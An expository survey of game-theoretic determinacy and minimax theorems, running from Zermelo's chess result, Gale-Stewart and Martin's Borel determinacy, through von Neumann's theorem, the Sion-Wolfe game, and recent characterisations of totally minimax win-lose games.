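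Textbooks usually name the result after Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found that most modern accounts misdescribe it. Zermelo did not use backward induction, and he allowed play to go on forever. He was mainly interested in how quickly a player in a winning position can force a win. He claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions in the game. A longer win would pass through some position twice, and the winner could have played at the first visit as he did at the second.

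Dénes König objected in 1927 that this argument works only if the loser always plays the same way in the same position. László Kalmár filled the gap a year or so later by proving, even for games with infinitely many positions, that a player who can force a win can do so without any position occurring twice. Larson (2010) judges in *Zermelo 1913* that the three-way statement about chess follows from Zermelo's claims, but that his arguments for those claims are incomplete.

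König also proved von Neumann's conjecture that if every position offers finitely many moves, a player who can force a win can do it within some fixed number of moves. This can fail when a position offers infinitely many moves. Khomskii (2013), in *Unbeatable Strategies*, describes a board on which the players take turns pushing one chip forward, and the first who cannot move loses. On her first move, player 2 sends the chip into one of infinitely many corridors. Whichever corridor she picks, its length makes her run out of moves first, but she can delay her defeat as long as she likes by picking a long one.

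### Games of infinite length

A game that never ends has no last move from which to work backwards. David Gale and Frank Stewart studied such games in 1953. Two players take turns naming natural numbers forever, each seeing all the earlier ones, and so produce an infinite sequence z. Player 1 wins if z belongs to a fixed set W of sequences, called his win set. Otherwise player 2 wins. The payoff is 1 if player 1 wins and 0 if player 2 wins.

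A pure strategy gives a next move for every finite sequence of earlier moves, and a winning strategy wins whatever the opponent does. The game is determined if one player has a winning strategy. Since the payoff is 0 or 1, L = 1 exactly when player 1 has a winning strategy, and U = 0 exactly when player 2 has one. A win-lose game therefore has a value exactly when it is determined, and it then also has a saddle point.

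Some of these games are easy to solve. Three are in Khomskii's notes:

- Player 1 wins if the number 5 occurs infinitely often. He names 5 every time.
- Player 1 wins if the sum of 1/(n + 1), over all the numbers n that the players name, is finite. Player 2 names 0 every time and makes the sum infinite. If the rules force her to name a number at least as large as the one before it, player 1 wins by naming 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
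- The win set is countable, say W = {w₀, w₁, w₂, …}. On her turn number i, player 2 names any number other than the one that wᵢ has in that place, so z differs from every sequence in W.

A general determinacy theorem needs a condition on W. Call W open if every sequence in W has a finite beginning such that all sequences with the same beginning are also in W. If W is open, any win by player 1 is certain after finitely many moves. W is closed if its complement is open, in which case any win by player 2 is certain after finitely many moves. Gale and Stewart proved that the game is determined if W is open or closed.

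Suppose that W is open. Call a position winning for player 1 if he has a strategy that wins from that position. If the starting position is not winning for player 1, then player 2 has a winning strategy.

1. Let p be a position where player 1 is to move and which is not winning for him. Then for every move a, player 2 has a reply b that leads to another position that is not winning for him. Otherwise some move a would lead to a winning position whatever she replied, and by playing a he could win from p.
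2. Player 2 always chooses such a reply. The start is not winning for player 1, so no position that he faces on his turn is winning for him.
3. Suppose that he wins all the same, so that the final sequence z is in W. Since W is open, some finite beginning of z already ensures this. Extend that beginning along z, if necessary, to a position where he is to move. He wins from there whatever happens, so the position is winning for him, which contradicts step 2.

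So z is not in W, and player 2 wins. If W is closed, the same argument works with the roles exchanged, so player 1 avoids positions that are winning for player 2.

Only step 3 uses the openness of W. Whenever player 1 has no winning strategy, steps 1 and 2 give player 2 a strategy that avoids every position from which player 1 can force a win, but this strategy need not win. Suppose that player 2 wins exactly when she names 5 infinitely often. She can always start doing so later, so no position is winning for player 1. Never naming 5 therefore passes the test in step 2, even though it loses. *Gale-Stewart Games* (Joosten, 2021), a computer-checked proof of the theorem, separates the same two parts. It shows that a player has a defensive strategy unless the other player has a winning one, and that a defensive strategy wins if the player's winning set is closed.

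Kalmár's work contains another way to find the winning positions when a win must come after finitely many moves. As Schwalbe and Walker describe it, player 1's winning positions form the smallest set that contains every position from which player 1 can move into the set and every position from which all of player 2's moves lead into it. On a finite board where player 1 wants a token to reach a goal, one can build this set step by step, starting from the goal.

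### An infinite game without a value

Some games of infinite length are not determined. Khomskii proves this and credits the result to Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus, who published it in 1962. The proof constructs a win set by going through the strategies in turn and ensuring that none of them is a winning strategy.

There are as many strategies as real numbers, because a strategy assigns a natural number to each of countably many finite sequences. Any one strategy is also compatible with as many plays as there are real numbers, since the opponent can name any infinite sequence of numbers. With the axiom of choice, one can list player 1's strategies as σ_α and player 2's as τ_α, so that each strategy has fewer predecessors than there are real numbers. The list is not an ordinary sequence, since it is uncountable, but one can still go through it in order. At stage α:

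1. Choose a play a_α that is compatible with τ_α and different from every b chosen so far.
2. Choose a play b_α that is compatible with σ_α and different from every a chosen so far, including a_α.

Such plays always exist, because the earlier stages have used fewer plays than the strategy allows. Let W be the set of all plays a_α, which contains none of the plays b_α. Player 1's strategy σ_α does not guarantee a win, because it can lead to b_α. Player 2's strategy τ_α does not guarantee a win either, because it can lead to a_α. So L = 0 and U = 1, although both players see every earlier move.

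The proof shows that W exists but does not describe it. Etessami notes that the axiom of choice also implies that undetermined games exist even if the players have only two options at each move. Mycielski and Steinhaus proposed replacing the axiom of choice with the axiom of determinacy, under which all games of this kind are determined. Most mathematicians keep the axiom of choice and ask instead which win sets guarantee that a game is determined.

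### Martin's theorem

The Borel sets are the sets one can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, and therefore also countable intersections. The set of sequences with infinitely many 5s is Borel because it is the intersection, over all n, of the open sets "some 5 occurs after place n". It is neither open nor closed, because any finite beginning can be extended to a sequence in the set or to one outside it.

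Philip Wolfe proved in 1955 that a game is determined if its win set is a countable union of closed sets or a countable intersection of open sets. Morton Davis extended this to the next level of the Borel hierarchy in 1964, and in 1975 Donald A. Martin proved that every game with a Borel win set is determined. Martin's theorem also holds if the players have infinitely many options at each move.

Khomskii notes that the usual axioms of set theory typically neither prove nor refute determinacy for natural classes of sets beyond the Borel sets. Martin's theorem is enough for ordinary purposes, because the win sets that arise in practice are nearly always Borel.

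### From winning to payoffs

Chess has draws, so the definition of a determined game does not apply to it directly. Khomskii therefore considers two games, one in which a draw counts as a win for White and one in which it counts as a win for Black. Both games are determined, so in chess either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. The second case occurs when White has a winning strategy in the first game and Black has one in the second.

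The same device handles bounded payoffs, with one win-lose game for each real number c. Let f(z) be the payoff of the infinite play z, and suppose that the set of plays with f(z) ≥ c is Borel for every c. Player 1 wins the game for c if f(z) ≥ c. Each of these games is determined by Martin's theorem. If player 1 has a winning strategy for some c, the same strategy wins for every smaller c. Let v be the supremum of the c for which he has a winning strategy; it is finite because the payoff is bounded.

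For any ε > 0, player 1 has a winning strategy for some threshold above v − ε, and this strategy guarantees him at least v − ε. He has no winning strategy for the threshold v + ε, so by determinacy player 2 has one, and it holds the payoff below v + ε. Therefore L = U = v, and both players have ε-optimal pure strategies for every ε > 0. Without determinacy, it would be possible that neither player had a winning strategy for the threshold v + ε.

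Determinacy also applies at the threshold v itself, where player 1 wins if the payoff is at least v. If player 1 has a winning strategy, it is optimal for him. Otherwise, player 2 has a strategy that keeps the payoff strictly below v in every play, and this is optimal for her. So at least one player always has an optimal strategy, as in the two-move games. The game has no equilibrium exactly when one player can force a payoff strictly better than the value, though not better by any fixed margin.

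Le Roux and Pauly (2014), in *Infinite sequential games with real-valued payoffs*, use a related argument that they trace to Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman. They divide the payoff range [0, 1] into k equal levels and treat payoffs on the same level as equal. An equilibrium of this coarser game is a 1/k-equilibrium of the original one. Their version also applies to games with countably many players whose interests need not be opposed.

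Their example of a game without an equilibrium has only one active player. At each stage player 1 chooses 0 or 1. If he chooses 1 exactly n times before his first 0, he receives n/(n + 1). If he never chooses 0, he receives 0. He can get as close to 1 as he likes by choosing 1 enough times before choosing 0, so the value is 1, but no strategy gives him exactly 1.

### When continuity restores the equilibrium

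The payoff in that game is discontinuous. As n grows, the plays in which he stops after n steps converge to the play in which he never stops, and their payoffs approach 1, but the payoff from never stopping is 0. A payoff function f is continuous if, for every play z and every ε > 0, all plays that share enough initial moves with z have payoffs within ε of f(z). Discounted sums of bounded payments are continuous because late moves change the sum very little.

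Le Roux and Pauly show that a game has a pure equilibrium if its payoff is continuous and every position offers finitely many moves. The equilibrium can be chosen to be subgame-perfect, meaning that the strategies still form an equilibrium from every position, including those never reached in play. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had proved this in 1983 for finitely many players, and Le Roux and Pauly extend it to countably many. In their proof, the strategy sets are compact, and every game with a continuous payoff is approximated by games whose payoff is settled after finitely many moves. Those games have equilibria by backward induction.

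In the zero-sum case, a more direct argument shows that both players have optimal strategies. The threshold argument gives a value v(p) to the game that starts from any position p. When player 1 is to move, v(p) is the largest value among the finitely many next positions, so he can move to one with the same value. Suppose he always does this. Player 2's moves cannot lower the value, so it never falls below the starting value. Let z be the resulting play and let ε > 0. After enough moves, all continuations have payoffs within ε of f(z), so the value of the position is also within ε of f(z). Hence f(z) is at least the starting value minus ε. Since this holds for every ε > 0, player 1's strategy is optimal. The same argument works for player 2.

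Without continuity, a player who preserves the value at every move can still do worse than the value, as the stopping game shows. If player 1 has chosen 1 at every move so far, the value of his position is 1, and choosing 1 again keeps it there. But if he chooses 1 forever, he gets 0.

An equilibrium may also fail to exist when a player has infinitely many moves to choose from. For example, if player 1 names a number below 1 and receives that amount, the payoff is continuous because it depends only on the first move, but there is no equilibrium because player 1 could always have named a larger number.

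Continuity is not necessary. Le Roux and Pauly prove that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists if a Borel payoff takes only finitely many values, even with infinitely many moves to choose from. If there are finitely many moves to choose from but infinitely many payoffs, they need to exclude only one kind of jump in the payoff. Whenever a sequence of plays converges and each play is better than the last for one of the players, the limit must be better for that player than every play in the sequence. The stopping game violates this condition.

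### Games without a first move

All these games have a first stage. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan (2025), in *Games with infinite past*, study games without one. The stages are …, −2, −1, 0, so play ends at stage 0 and infinitely many moves precede each stage. The players still see all earlier moves.

In one of their examples, player 1 moves at even stages and player 2 at odd stages, and each chooses 0 or 1. Player 1 wins if player 2 has chosen 1 at least once. His own moves make no difference. If the game had a first stage, player 2 would always choose 0 and win. Without one, there are two equilibria with different winners:

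- Both players always choose 0. Player 2 wins, and player 1 can do nothing about it.
- Both players always choose 1. Player 1 wins. At any stage player 2 has already chosen 1 infinitely often, so she cannot undo her loss by changing what she does from then on.

Player 1's payoff is 1 in one equilibrium and −1 in the other, so the game has no value. This could not happen in strategic form, where all saddle points of a zero-sum game give the same payoff. The proof pairs one player's strategy from the first equilibrium with the other player's strategy from the second, and it requires this pair to have a payoff. If the game has a first stage, every pair does, because the strategies determine the first move, then the second, and so on. If the past is infinite, there is no first move, and a pair of strategies may be consistent with several plays or none.

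Even with a single player, a strategy can fit more than one play or none. The strategy "repeat the previous choice" fits both the play of all 0s and the play of all 1s. The strategy "choose 0 if every earlier choice was 1, and otherwise choose 1" fits no play. A play of all 1s breaks the rule at every stage. If a play contains a 0 at some stage, every earlier choice must have been 1, but then the rule required a 0 at the stage before.

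The second equilibrium only rules out gains from changing strategy from some stage on, but player 2 could have chosen 0 all along. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore also define a strong equilibrium, which allows a player to change the whole strategy, including the infinite past. They prove that both definitions allow the same plays if at least two players move infinitely often in every play. In the example, player 1 can choose 1 as long as everyone has always chosen 1, and otherwise follow the rule that fits no play. If player 2 then switches to always choosing 0, no play is compatible with the two strategies, so the switch doesn't give her a better outcome.

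The game in the example has a value again once the distant past is fixed. The paper groups together all plays that agree up to some stage, and so differ in at most finitely many moves. The value is −1 in a group where player 2 has chosen 1 only finitely often, because within that group she could have chosen 0 throughout, and 1 in a group where she has chosen 1 infinitely often. The rules do not determine which group the players are in, and no move can change it.

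Determinacy is also weaker in games with an infinite past. If there is a first stage, every Borel win set gives an equilibrium. Without one, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if W is a countable union of closed sets or a countable intersection of open sets, the classes that Wolfe covered in 1955 for games with a first stage. One level higher in the Borel hierarchy, they construct a win-lose game with no equilibrium, although each position has finitely many moves left and is therefore winning for one of the players. Roughly, each player has an action to repeat until the end, and the player who began the final repetition earlier wins. Because the other player could have started sooner, every play passes through positions that are winning for player 1 and others that are winning for player 2. The eventual loser could therefore have forced a win at some point, so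 no play can come from an equilibrium.

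## Mixed strategies and von Neumann's theorem

When neither player sees the other's choice, even a small game such as Matching Pennies can lack a value in pure strategies. Von Neumann's theorem says that every finite zero-sum game has a value and an equilibrium if the players may randomise. With infinitely many pure strategies, randomising guarantees a value only under further conditions.

### The mixed extension of Matching Pennies

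If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, the expected payoff in Matching Pennies is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If heads counts as 1 and tails as −1, then x = 2p − 1 is player 1's average choice and y = 2q − 1 is player 2's. The mixed extension is therefore the game with payoff xy on [−1,1] × [−1,1], and the four corners of this square are the pure strategy pairs of the original game.

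Its only saddle point is (0, 0), where both players toss fair coins. Any other x guarantees player 1 only −|x|, and any other y lets player 1 earn |y|.

### Von Neumann's theorem for finite tables

Take a table with m rows and n columns, and let a_ij be the payoff in row i and column j. A mixed strategy of player 1 is a list p = (p₁, …, p_m) of nonnegative numbers with sum 1, and a mixed strategy of player 2 is a similar list q of length n. The expected payoff is

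F(p,q) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i a_ij q_j.

It is bilinear, and therefore concave in p and convex in q. Both sets of lists are convex and compact.

For a fixed p, any mixed strategy of player 2 gives a weighted average of the payoffs in the n columns, which is never below the smallest of them. So the guarantee of p is the smallest column payoff, and player 1 only has to consider player 2's pure replies. This guarantee is continuous in p, so some p attains the lower value of the mixed extension. By the same argument, some q attains the upper value.

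Von Neumann's theorem states that

max_p min_q F(p,q) = min_q max_p F(p,q).

Since both sides are attained, the mixed extension has a saddle point. This is a theorem about pure strategies in an infinite game, in which player 1 chooses a point p, player 2 chooses a point q, and player 2 pays player 1 F(p,q). Because its proof uses the geometry of the two strategy sets and the shape of F, mathematicians could later extend it to payoffs unrelated to probability.

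### The theorem in pictures

Holzman's table with rows (8, 3) and (1, 5) has lower value 3 and upper value 5 in pure strategies. Each column corresponds to a point in the plane whose horizontal coordinate is the first row's payoff and whose vertical coordinate is the second row's, so the columns are the points (8, 1) and (3, 5). Player 2 can reach every point on the segment between these points by mixing the columns, and she wants both coordinates to be small.

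Player 2 can cap her expected payment at c exactly when the segment meets the quadrant of points whose coordinates are both at most c. For small c, the quadrant and the segment don't meet. As c grows, the quadrant's corner (c, c) moves up the diagonal and first touches the segment at (37/9, 37/9), which she reaches by choosing the first column with probability 2/9. So the upper value is 37/9, or about 4.11.

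The segment lies on the line (4/9)u + (5/9)v = 37/9, whose coefficients are player 1's optimal probabilities. If he picks the first row with probability 4/9, his expected payoff is 37/9 against both columns, so the lower value is also 37/9. The line separates the segment from the interior of the quadrant, and the general proof finds player 1's strategy in the same way.

### A proof by separating convex sets

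Let L be the lower value of the mixed extension and U its upper value. Since L ≤ U always holds, it is enough to find a q that caps player 2's payment at L. For each q, let w(q) be the list of m numbers

w_i = Σ_j a_ij q_j − L,

which are the amounts by which player 2's expected payment exceeds L in each row. Let C be the set of all these lists. It is convex because player 2 can mix, and it is compact. Let N be the set of lists with no positive entry. If C and N have a common point w(q), then q caps the payment at L, and the proof is finished. Suppose they have none.

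1. The point of N nearest to a list w is the one in which zeros replace the positive entries of w. The squared distance from w to N is therefore the sum of the squares of the positive entries. This is a continuous function of w, so it has a minimum on C, at some list w*.
2. Let r_i be w*_i if w*_i is positive and 0 otherwise. Since w* is not in N, at least one r_i is positive.
3. Take any w in C and move from w* a fraction t of the way towards w. The new point is in C because C is convex, so it is no closer to N than w* is. The squared distance therefore cannot start to fall as t increases from 0. Its rate of change at t = 0 is 2 Σ r_i(w_i − w*_i), so this sum is not negative. Hence Σ r_i w_i ≥ Σ r_i w*_i = Σ r_i² > 0.
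4. Divide every r_i by their sum to get a list of probabilities p. By step 3, there is a positive number d such that Σ p_i w_i(q) ≥ d for every q. So p guarantees player 1 at least L + d.

No strategy guarantees more than L, so this is a contradiction, and C and N do meet. Hence U ≤ L.

In Holzman's table, replacing L by the slightly smaller number 4 makes the segment and the quadrant disjoint. The point on the segment nearest the quadrant exceeds 4 by 4/41 in the first row and by 5/41 in the second. Dividing these excesses by their sum gives the probabilities 4/9 and 5/9.

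Other elementary proofs start from linear inequalities. Simons writes in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs* that Jean Ville gave the first one in 1938, and that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern adopted it in their book on game theory. *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination* (2024) treats the players' problems as two systems of inequalities. Player 1 looks for the largest v such that some p gives an expected payoff of at least v in every column, and player 2 looks for the smallest v such that some q keeps the expected payoff at or below v in every row. Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes the unknowns one at a time by combining each lower bound on an unknown with each upper bound on it. The method uses only ordinary arithmetic, so if the payoffs are rational, the value is rational and both players have optimal strategies with rational probabilities.

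### What von Neumann proved in 1928

Later accounts differ about what the original theorem covered. Calder and Simons state it for the bilinear payoff of a finite matrix game. Holzman credits von Neumann with a version for continuous payoffs, concave in one variable and convex in the other, on any compact convex sets in Euclidean space. The theorem in the 1928 paper, as quoted in Kjeldsen's *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001), matches neither account.

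Von Neumann considered continuous functions f(ξ,η) of two lists of nonnegative numbers, each with sum at most 1. A list of probabilities takes this form when we drop its last entry, which the others determine. He required a property he labelled (K). For any fixed η, if f is at least A at two of player 1's choices of ξ, then it is at least A at every weighted average of them. For any fixed ξ, if f is at most A at two of player 2's choices of η, then it is at most A at every weighted average of them. In modern terms, f is quasi-concave in ξ and quasi-convex in η.

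Bilinear payoffs have this property, but so do many others. One example is (xy)³ on [−1,1] × [−1,1], which is neither concave in x nor convex in y. It has the property because xy is the payoff in the mixed extension of Matching Pennies, and cubing preserves the order of payoffs. Von Neumann's 1928 theorem therefore covers more general payoffs than any of the three later accounts suggests, though its strategy sets are less general than those in Holzman's account. The theorem that Simons dates to 1937 has the same condition on the payoff but allows any compact convex strategy sets in Euclidean space.

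The 1928 proof uses intervals of best replies instead of separating convex sets. Von Neumann first showed that maximising or minimising f over one variable leaves a continuous function with property (K). He could therefore treat the variables one at a time, which reduced the problem to exchanging one maximum with one minimum for a function of two variables x and y. By (K), player 2's best replies to any x form an interval, and so do player 1's best replies to any y. Let D(x) be the set of player 1's best replies to any of player 2's best replies to x. Von Neumann proved that D(x) is also an interval and that some x* lies in D(x*). Player 2 then has a best reply y* to x* such that x* is also a best reply to y*, so (x*, y*) is a saddle point.

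In the game with payoff xy on [−1,1] × [−1,1], player 2's best reply to any positive x is −1, and player 1's best reply to that is −1, so D(x) = {−1}. Similarly, D(x) = {1} for any negative x. Every y is a best reply to x = 0, and every x is a best reply to y = 0, so D(0) = [−1,1]. So x = 0 is the only point that belongs to its own set D(x).

Mathematicians would now call x* a fixed point of the map D, which assigns a set to each point. Kjeldsen emphasises that von Neumann mentioned neither fixed points nor systems of linear inequalities in 1928. He connected his theorem to both in his 1937 paper on a model of an expanding economy. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani analysed the 1937 proof and found the fixed-point theorem that now bears his name.

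Émile Borel published on games of this kind in the early 1920s but did not prove the theorem. In 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was the true founder of game theory, and that the minimax theorem mattered less than people thought because it followed easily from older results on linear inequalities. Kjeldsen replies that a theorem's importance depends on the context in which someone finds it, even if the theorem later proves equivalent to a known one.

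### Infinitely many pure strategies

A mixed strategy on an interval such as [0,1] is a probability measure, which assigns a probability to every Borel set of choices. The expected payoff is an integral, and a player still needs to consider only the opponent's pure replies.

If f is continuous on the unit square, then for every ε > 0 there is a finite grid in [0,1] such that the payoff changes by at most ε when either player moves to the nearest grid point. By von Neumann's theorem, the game restricted to the grid has a value v. Player 1's optimal strategy there earns at least v against every grid point, so it earns at least v − ε against every y in [0,1]. Similarly, Player 2's optimal strategy holds the payoff to at most v + ε against every x in [0,1]. Hence U − L ≤ 2ε for every ε > 0, so the game has a value in mixed strategies. Ville proved this in 1938, also by comparing the game with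 finite grids.

Both players also have optimal mixed strategies. Any sequence of probability measures on [0,1] has a subsequence that converges to a probability measure, in the sense that the average of every continuous function converges to its average under the limit. If a player takes a sequence of strategies whose guarantees approach the value, the limit of such a subsequence is therefore optimal.

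Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem covers some discontinuous payoffs. Let X and Y be compact Hausdorff spaces, where Hausdorff means that any two distinct points lie in disjoint open sets. If f is upper semicontinuous or lower semicontinuous as a function of the pair (x, y), the game has a value in mixed strategies.

One can prove the theorem by approximation when the payoff f is bounded and upper semicontinuous on the unit square. Such an f is the limit of a decreasing sequence of continuous functions f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ …. The game with payoff f_k has a value v_k, and these values decrease to a limit v.

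- Player 2 can hold f_k to v_k, and f is never larger than f_k. So U ≤ v_k for every k, and therefore U ≤ v.
- Let μ_k be an optimal strategy of player 1 for the payoff f_k, and let μ be the limit of a convergent subsequence. Fix y and j. For k ≥ j, the strategy μ_k earns at least v against y when the payoff is f_k, and so also when it is the larger function f_j. Since f_j is continuous, μ earns at least v too. Letting j grow shows that μ earns at least v when the payoff is f. Hence L ≥ v.

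So the value is v, and player 1 has an optimal strategy, but player 2 may have none. For example, suppose player 2 chooses y in [0,1], and the payoff to player 1 is y if y > 0 and 1 if y = 0. This payoff is upper semicontinuous and the value is 0, but every mixed strategy of player 2 gives a positive expected payoff.

### The larger-number game

Glicksberg's theorem fails without compactness. In the larger-number game, for example, each player names a positive integer, and the larger number wins. In Holzman's version, player 1 wins ties, and the payoff is 1 if he wins and 0 if he loses.

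Every finite subgame, in which each player has only finitely many numbers to choose from, has a saddle point in pure strategies. The player with the largest available number wins by naming it, and player 1 wins if the largest numbers are equal. The whole game has no largest number and, like the earlier version with payoffs 1 and −1, no value in pure strategies, since its lower value is 0 and its upper value is 1.

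Mixed strategies do not narrow this gap. Suppose player 1 names s with probability p_s. Since these probabilities add up to 1, for every ε > 0 there is a number t such that he names t or more with probability less than ε. If player 2 names t, player 1 wins with probability less than ε. So no mixed strategy guarantees player 1 any fixed positive probability of winning, and L = 0. By the same argument, U = 1. Fan's theorem does not apply. The mixed strategies form convex sets and the expected payoff is bilinear, but no topology makes one player's set compact and the payoff suitably semicontinuous.

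The finite versions of the game also don't show that the full game has no value. If both players may name any number from 1 to n, player 1 wins. If player 2 may also name n + 1, she wins. Both kinds of finite game approach the full game as n grows, but the value stays at 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second.

### The game of Sion and Wolfe

Mixed strategies can also fail when the strategy sets are compact. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which each player chooses a number in [0,1] and the payoff is

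- f(x,y) = 1 if y < x or y > x + 1/2,
- f(x,y) = 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,
- f(x,y) = −1 if x < y < x + 1/2.

Player 2 wins if her number exceeds player 1's by less than 1/2. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) note in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* that the game describes a contest over two battlefields in which one side has a head start. Sion and Wolfe proved that the game's lower value in mixed strategies is 1/3 and its upper value is 3/7.

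Player 1 guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each. These choices earn him, respectively, −1, 1 and 1 if 0 < y < 1/2; 0, 0 and 1 if y = 1/2; 1, −1 and 1 if 1/2 < y < 1; and 1, 0 and 0 if y = 1. The average is 1/3 in each of these cases and 2/3 if y = 0.

Player 1 cannot guarantee more. Suppose player 2 knows his mixed strategy, but not the number he will draw from it. She chooses 1 with probability 2/3, and otherwise a number y below 1/2 but so close to it that player 1 almost never chooses a number in [y, 1/2). Ignoring that rare case, he earns the following amounts.

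| Player 1's choice | Against y just below 1/2 | Against y = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| exactly 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| exactly 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Since she can make the rare case as unlikely as she wants, no strategy of player 1 guarantees more than 1/3.

Player 2 can cap the expected payoff at 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Against this strategy, player 1 earns exactly 3/7 if he chooses 0, 1, or any number strictly between 1/4 and 1/2, and less otherwise. Player 2 cannot enforce a lower cap, because if player 1 knows her mixed strategy, he can choose 0 with probability 2/7, 1 with probability 4/7, and a number just below 1/2 with probability 1/7. By taking that last number close enough to 1/2, he can make any shortfall below 3/7 as small as he likes.

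The gap is 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, so for every pair of mixed strategies, at least one player can gain at least 1/21 by deviating. In both arguments, the better-informed player picks a number below 1/2 that is larger than almost everything the opponent chooses below 1/2. There is no largest number below 1/2, just as there is no largest integer. When both players choose numbers below 1/2, the higher number wins and ties are draws, so the game contains a version of the larger-number game.

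Glicksberg's theorem does not apply because the payoff is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous along the lines y = x and y = x + 1/2. Changing the payoff only on these lines can give the game a value. If the payoff there is 1, it is upper semicontinuous everywhere, and player 1 always wins by choosing x = 1. If the payoff there is −1, it is lower semicontinuous everywhere, and the value is 0. In that case, it is optimal for player 1 to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and for player 2 to choose 1/2 or 1 with equal probability.

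Whether the game has a value also depends on the position of the upper line. Aspect and Ewerhart replace x + 1/2 by x + α. The game has value 1/3 for every α between 1/2 and 1 and value 1/2 for every α between 1/3 and 1/2, but it has no value at α = 1/2.

They also restrict both players to an equally spaced grid with n steps. If n is odd, no two grid points differ by exactly 1/2. One can then either keep the payoff or move the line to the nearest possible position above or below. The values for n ≥ 4 are as follows.

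| Finite version | Value |
|---|---|
| n even, original payoff | 2/5 |
| n odd, original payoff | 3/7 |
| n odd, line moved up | 1/3 |
| n odd, line moved down | 1/2 |

None of these values changes as n grows. They can lie between the lower and upper values of the infinite game, equal one of them, or exceed both. If the payoff is continuous, however, the values of the grid games converge to the value of the infinite game.

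### Which win-lose games have a value

In a win-lose game with payoffs of 1 and 0, the expected payoff is player 1's probability of winning. A game has the minimax property if its lower and upper values in mixed strategies are equal. According to two recent theorems, the larger-number game is the main obstacle to this property.

A game can contain the larger-number game and still have a value. For example, if player 2 may also name ∞, which beats every integer, she can always win, so the value is 0. Holzman therefore looks for games that have the minimax property and whose subgames all have it too, and calls them totally minimax. A subgame keeps only some of each player's strategies. A totally minimax game cannot contain a copy of the larger-number game, meaning strategies s₁, s₂, … of player 1 and t₁, t₂, … of player 2 such that s_i beats t_j exactly when i ≥ j.

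Hanneke, Livni and Moran proved the converse for games of finite VC dimension in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021). Their theorem states that a win-lose game of finite VC dimension is totally minimax if and only if it contains no copy of the larger-number game. The VC dimension, a concept from statistical learning theory, measures how varied the strategies' winning patterns are. It is the largest n for which player 2 has n strategies such that, for every subset of them, some strategy of player 1 beats exactly the strategies in that subset. If there is no largest n, the VC dimension is infinite.

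Holzman proved the same equivalence without any condition on the VC dimension. Two examples show how the conditions differ. In both, each player first chooses a block k = 1, 2, 3, …, and player 2 wins if the blocks differ.

- Within block k, player 1 names a subset of {1, …, k} and player 2 names an element of {1, …, k}. Player 1 wins if his subset contains her element. The VC dimension is infinite, because player 1 can select any subset of an arbitrarily large block. There is no copy of the larger-number game, since all of its strategies would have to come from one finite block. Holzman's theorem applies here, but the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues does not.
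- Within block k, each player names a number from 1 to k, and player 1 wins if his is at least as large. The VC dimension is 1, and again no infinite copy fits into a block, so both theorems apply. The game does contain finite larger-number games of every size.

Hanneke and colleagues needed only a narrower result for their work on online learning, where a program makes predictions one at a time and learns from its mistakes. Their result covers games in which the finite larger-number games have bounded size, so it excludes both examples.

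### How the two proofs work

Hanneke and colleagues assume that L < U and construct a copy of the larger-number game. They choose mixed strategies for the two players alternately, p₁, q₁, p₂, q₂, and so on. Each p_k earns at least (L + 2U)/3 against every pure strategy that player 2 has used so far. Every pure strategy that player 1 has used so far earns at most (2L + U)/3 against q_k. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that these strategies exist, because a win-lose game has only finitely many different rows or columns when the opponent is limited to finitely many pure strategies.

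Because the VC dimension is finite, one can then replace each mixed strategy by an equal mixture of a bounded number of pure strategies, with only a small change in payoffs. The payoff table for each p_i against each q_j therefore has bounded size and contains only 0s and 1s, so there are finitely many possible tables. By Ramsey's theorem, one can pass to a subsequence where the table depends only on the order of i and j. Since Player 1 does better on average when his strategy is the later one, in at least one position of the table he wins when his strategy comes later and loses when it comes earlier. The pure strategies in that position form a copy of the larger-number game.

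If the VC dimension is infinite, the tables may grow without limit, and this argument fails. Holzman instead uses compactness. Suppose first that each player has countably many strategies, and write each strategy of player 1 as an infinite list of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each strategy of player 2. The set of all such lists is compact if convergence means that each entry eventually stops changing.

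If player 2 is restricted to her first n strategies, the game is equivalent to a finite one, so it has a value v_n. These values decrease to some v as n grows. She can therefore hold player 1's chance of winning to any number above v. Player 1's optimal strategies in the restricted games have a subsequence that converges to a probability distribution on lists. This distribution wins with probability at least v against each of her strategies, but it may include lists that are limits of his strategies and not strategies themselves.

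In the larger-number game, for example, the lists for 1, 2, 3, … converge to a list of 1s only. This list corresponds to naming ∞, which player 1 cannot do or imitate by mixing. Holzman shows that if a game contains no copy of the larger-number game, then for any limit list and any ε > 0, player 1 has a mixed strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − ε against every strategy that the list beats. Replacing the limit lists with such mixtures lowers player 1's guaranteed probability of winning by an arbitrarily small amount, so L ≥ v. For uncountable games, Holzman uses the alternating construction of Hanneke and colleagues, which produces a countable subgame without the minimax property from a game that lacks it.

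### Using the characterisation

Checking directly whether a game contains a copy of the larger-number game may be hard, but Holzman gives some easy tests. For instance, a game is totally minimax if each strategy of player 2 loses to only finitely many of player 1's, or if each strategy of player 1 loses to only finitely many of player 2's.

The minimax property does not ensure that optimal strategies exist. Suppose that each player names a positive integer, and player 1 wins if the numbers are equal. For any N, player 2 can choose among the first N numbers with equal probability and lose with probability at most 1/N, so the value is 0. But each of player 2's mixed strategies gives some number a positive probability, and player 1 can name that number. So player 2 has no optimal strategy.

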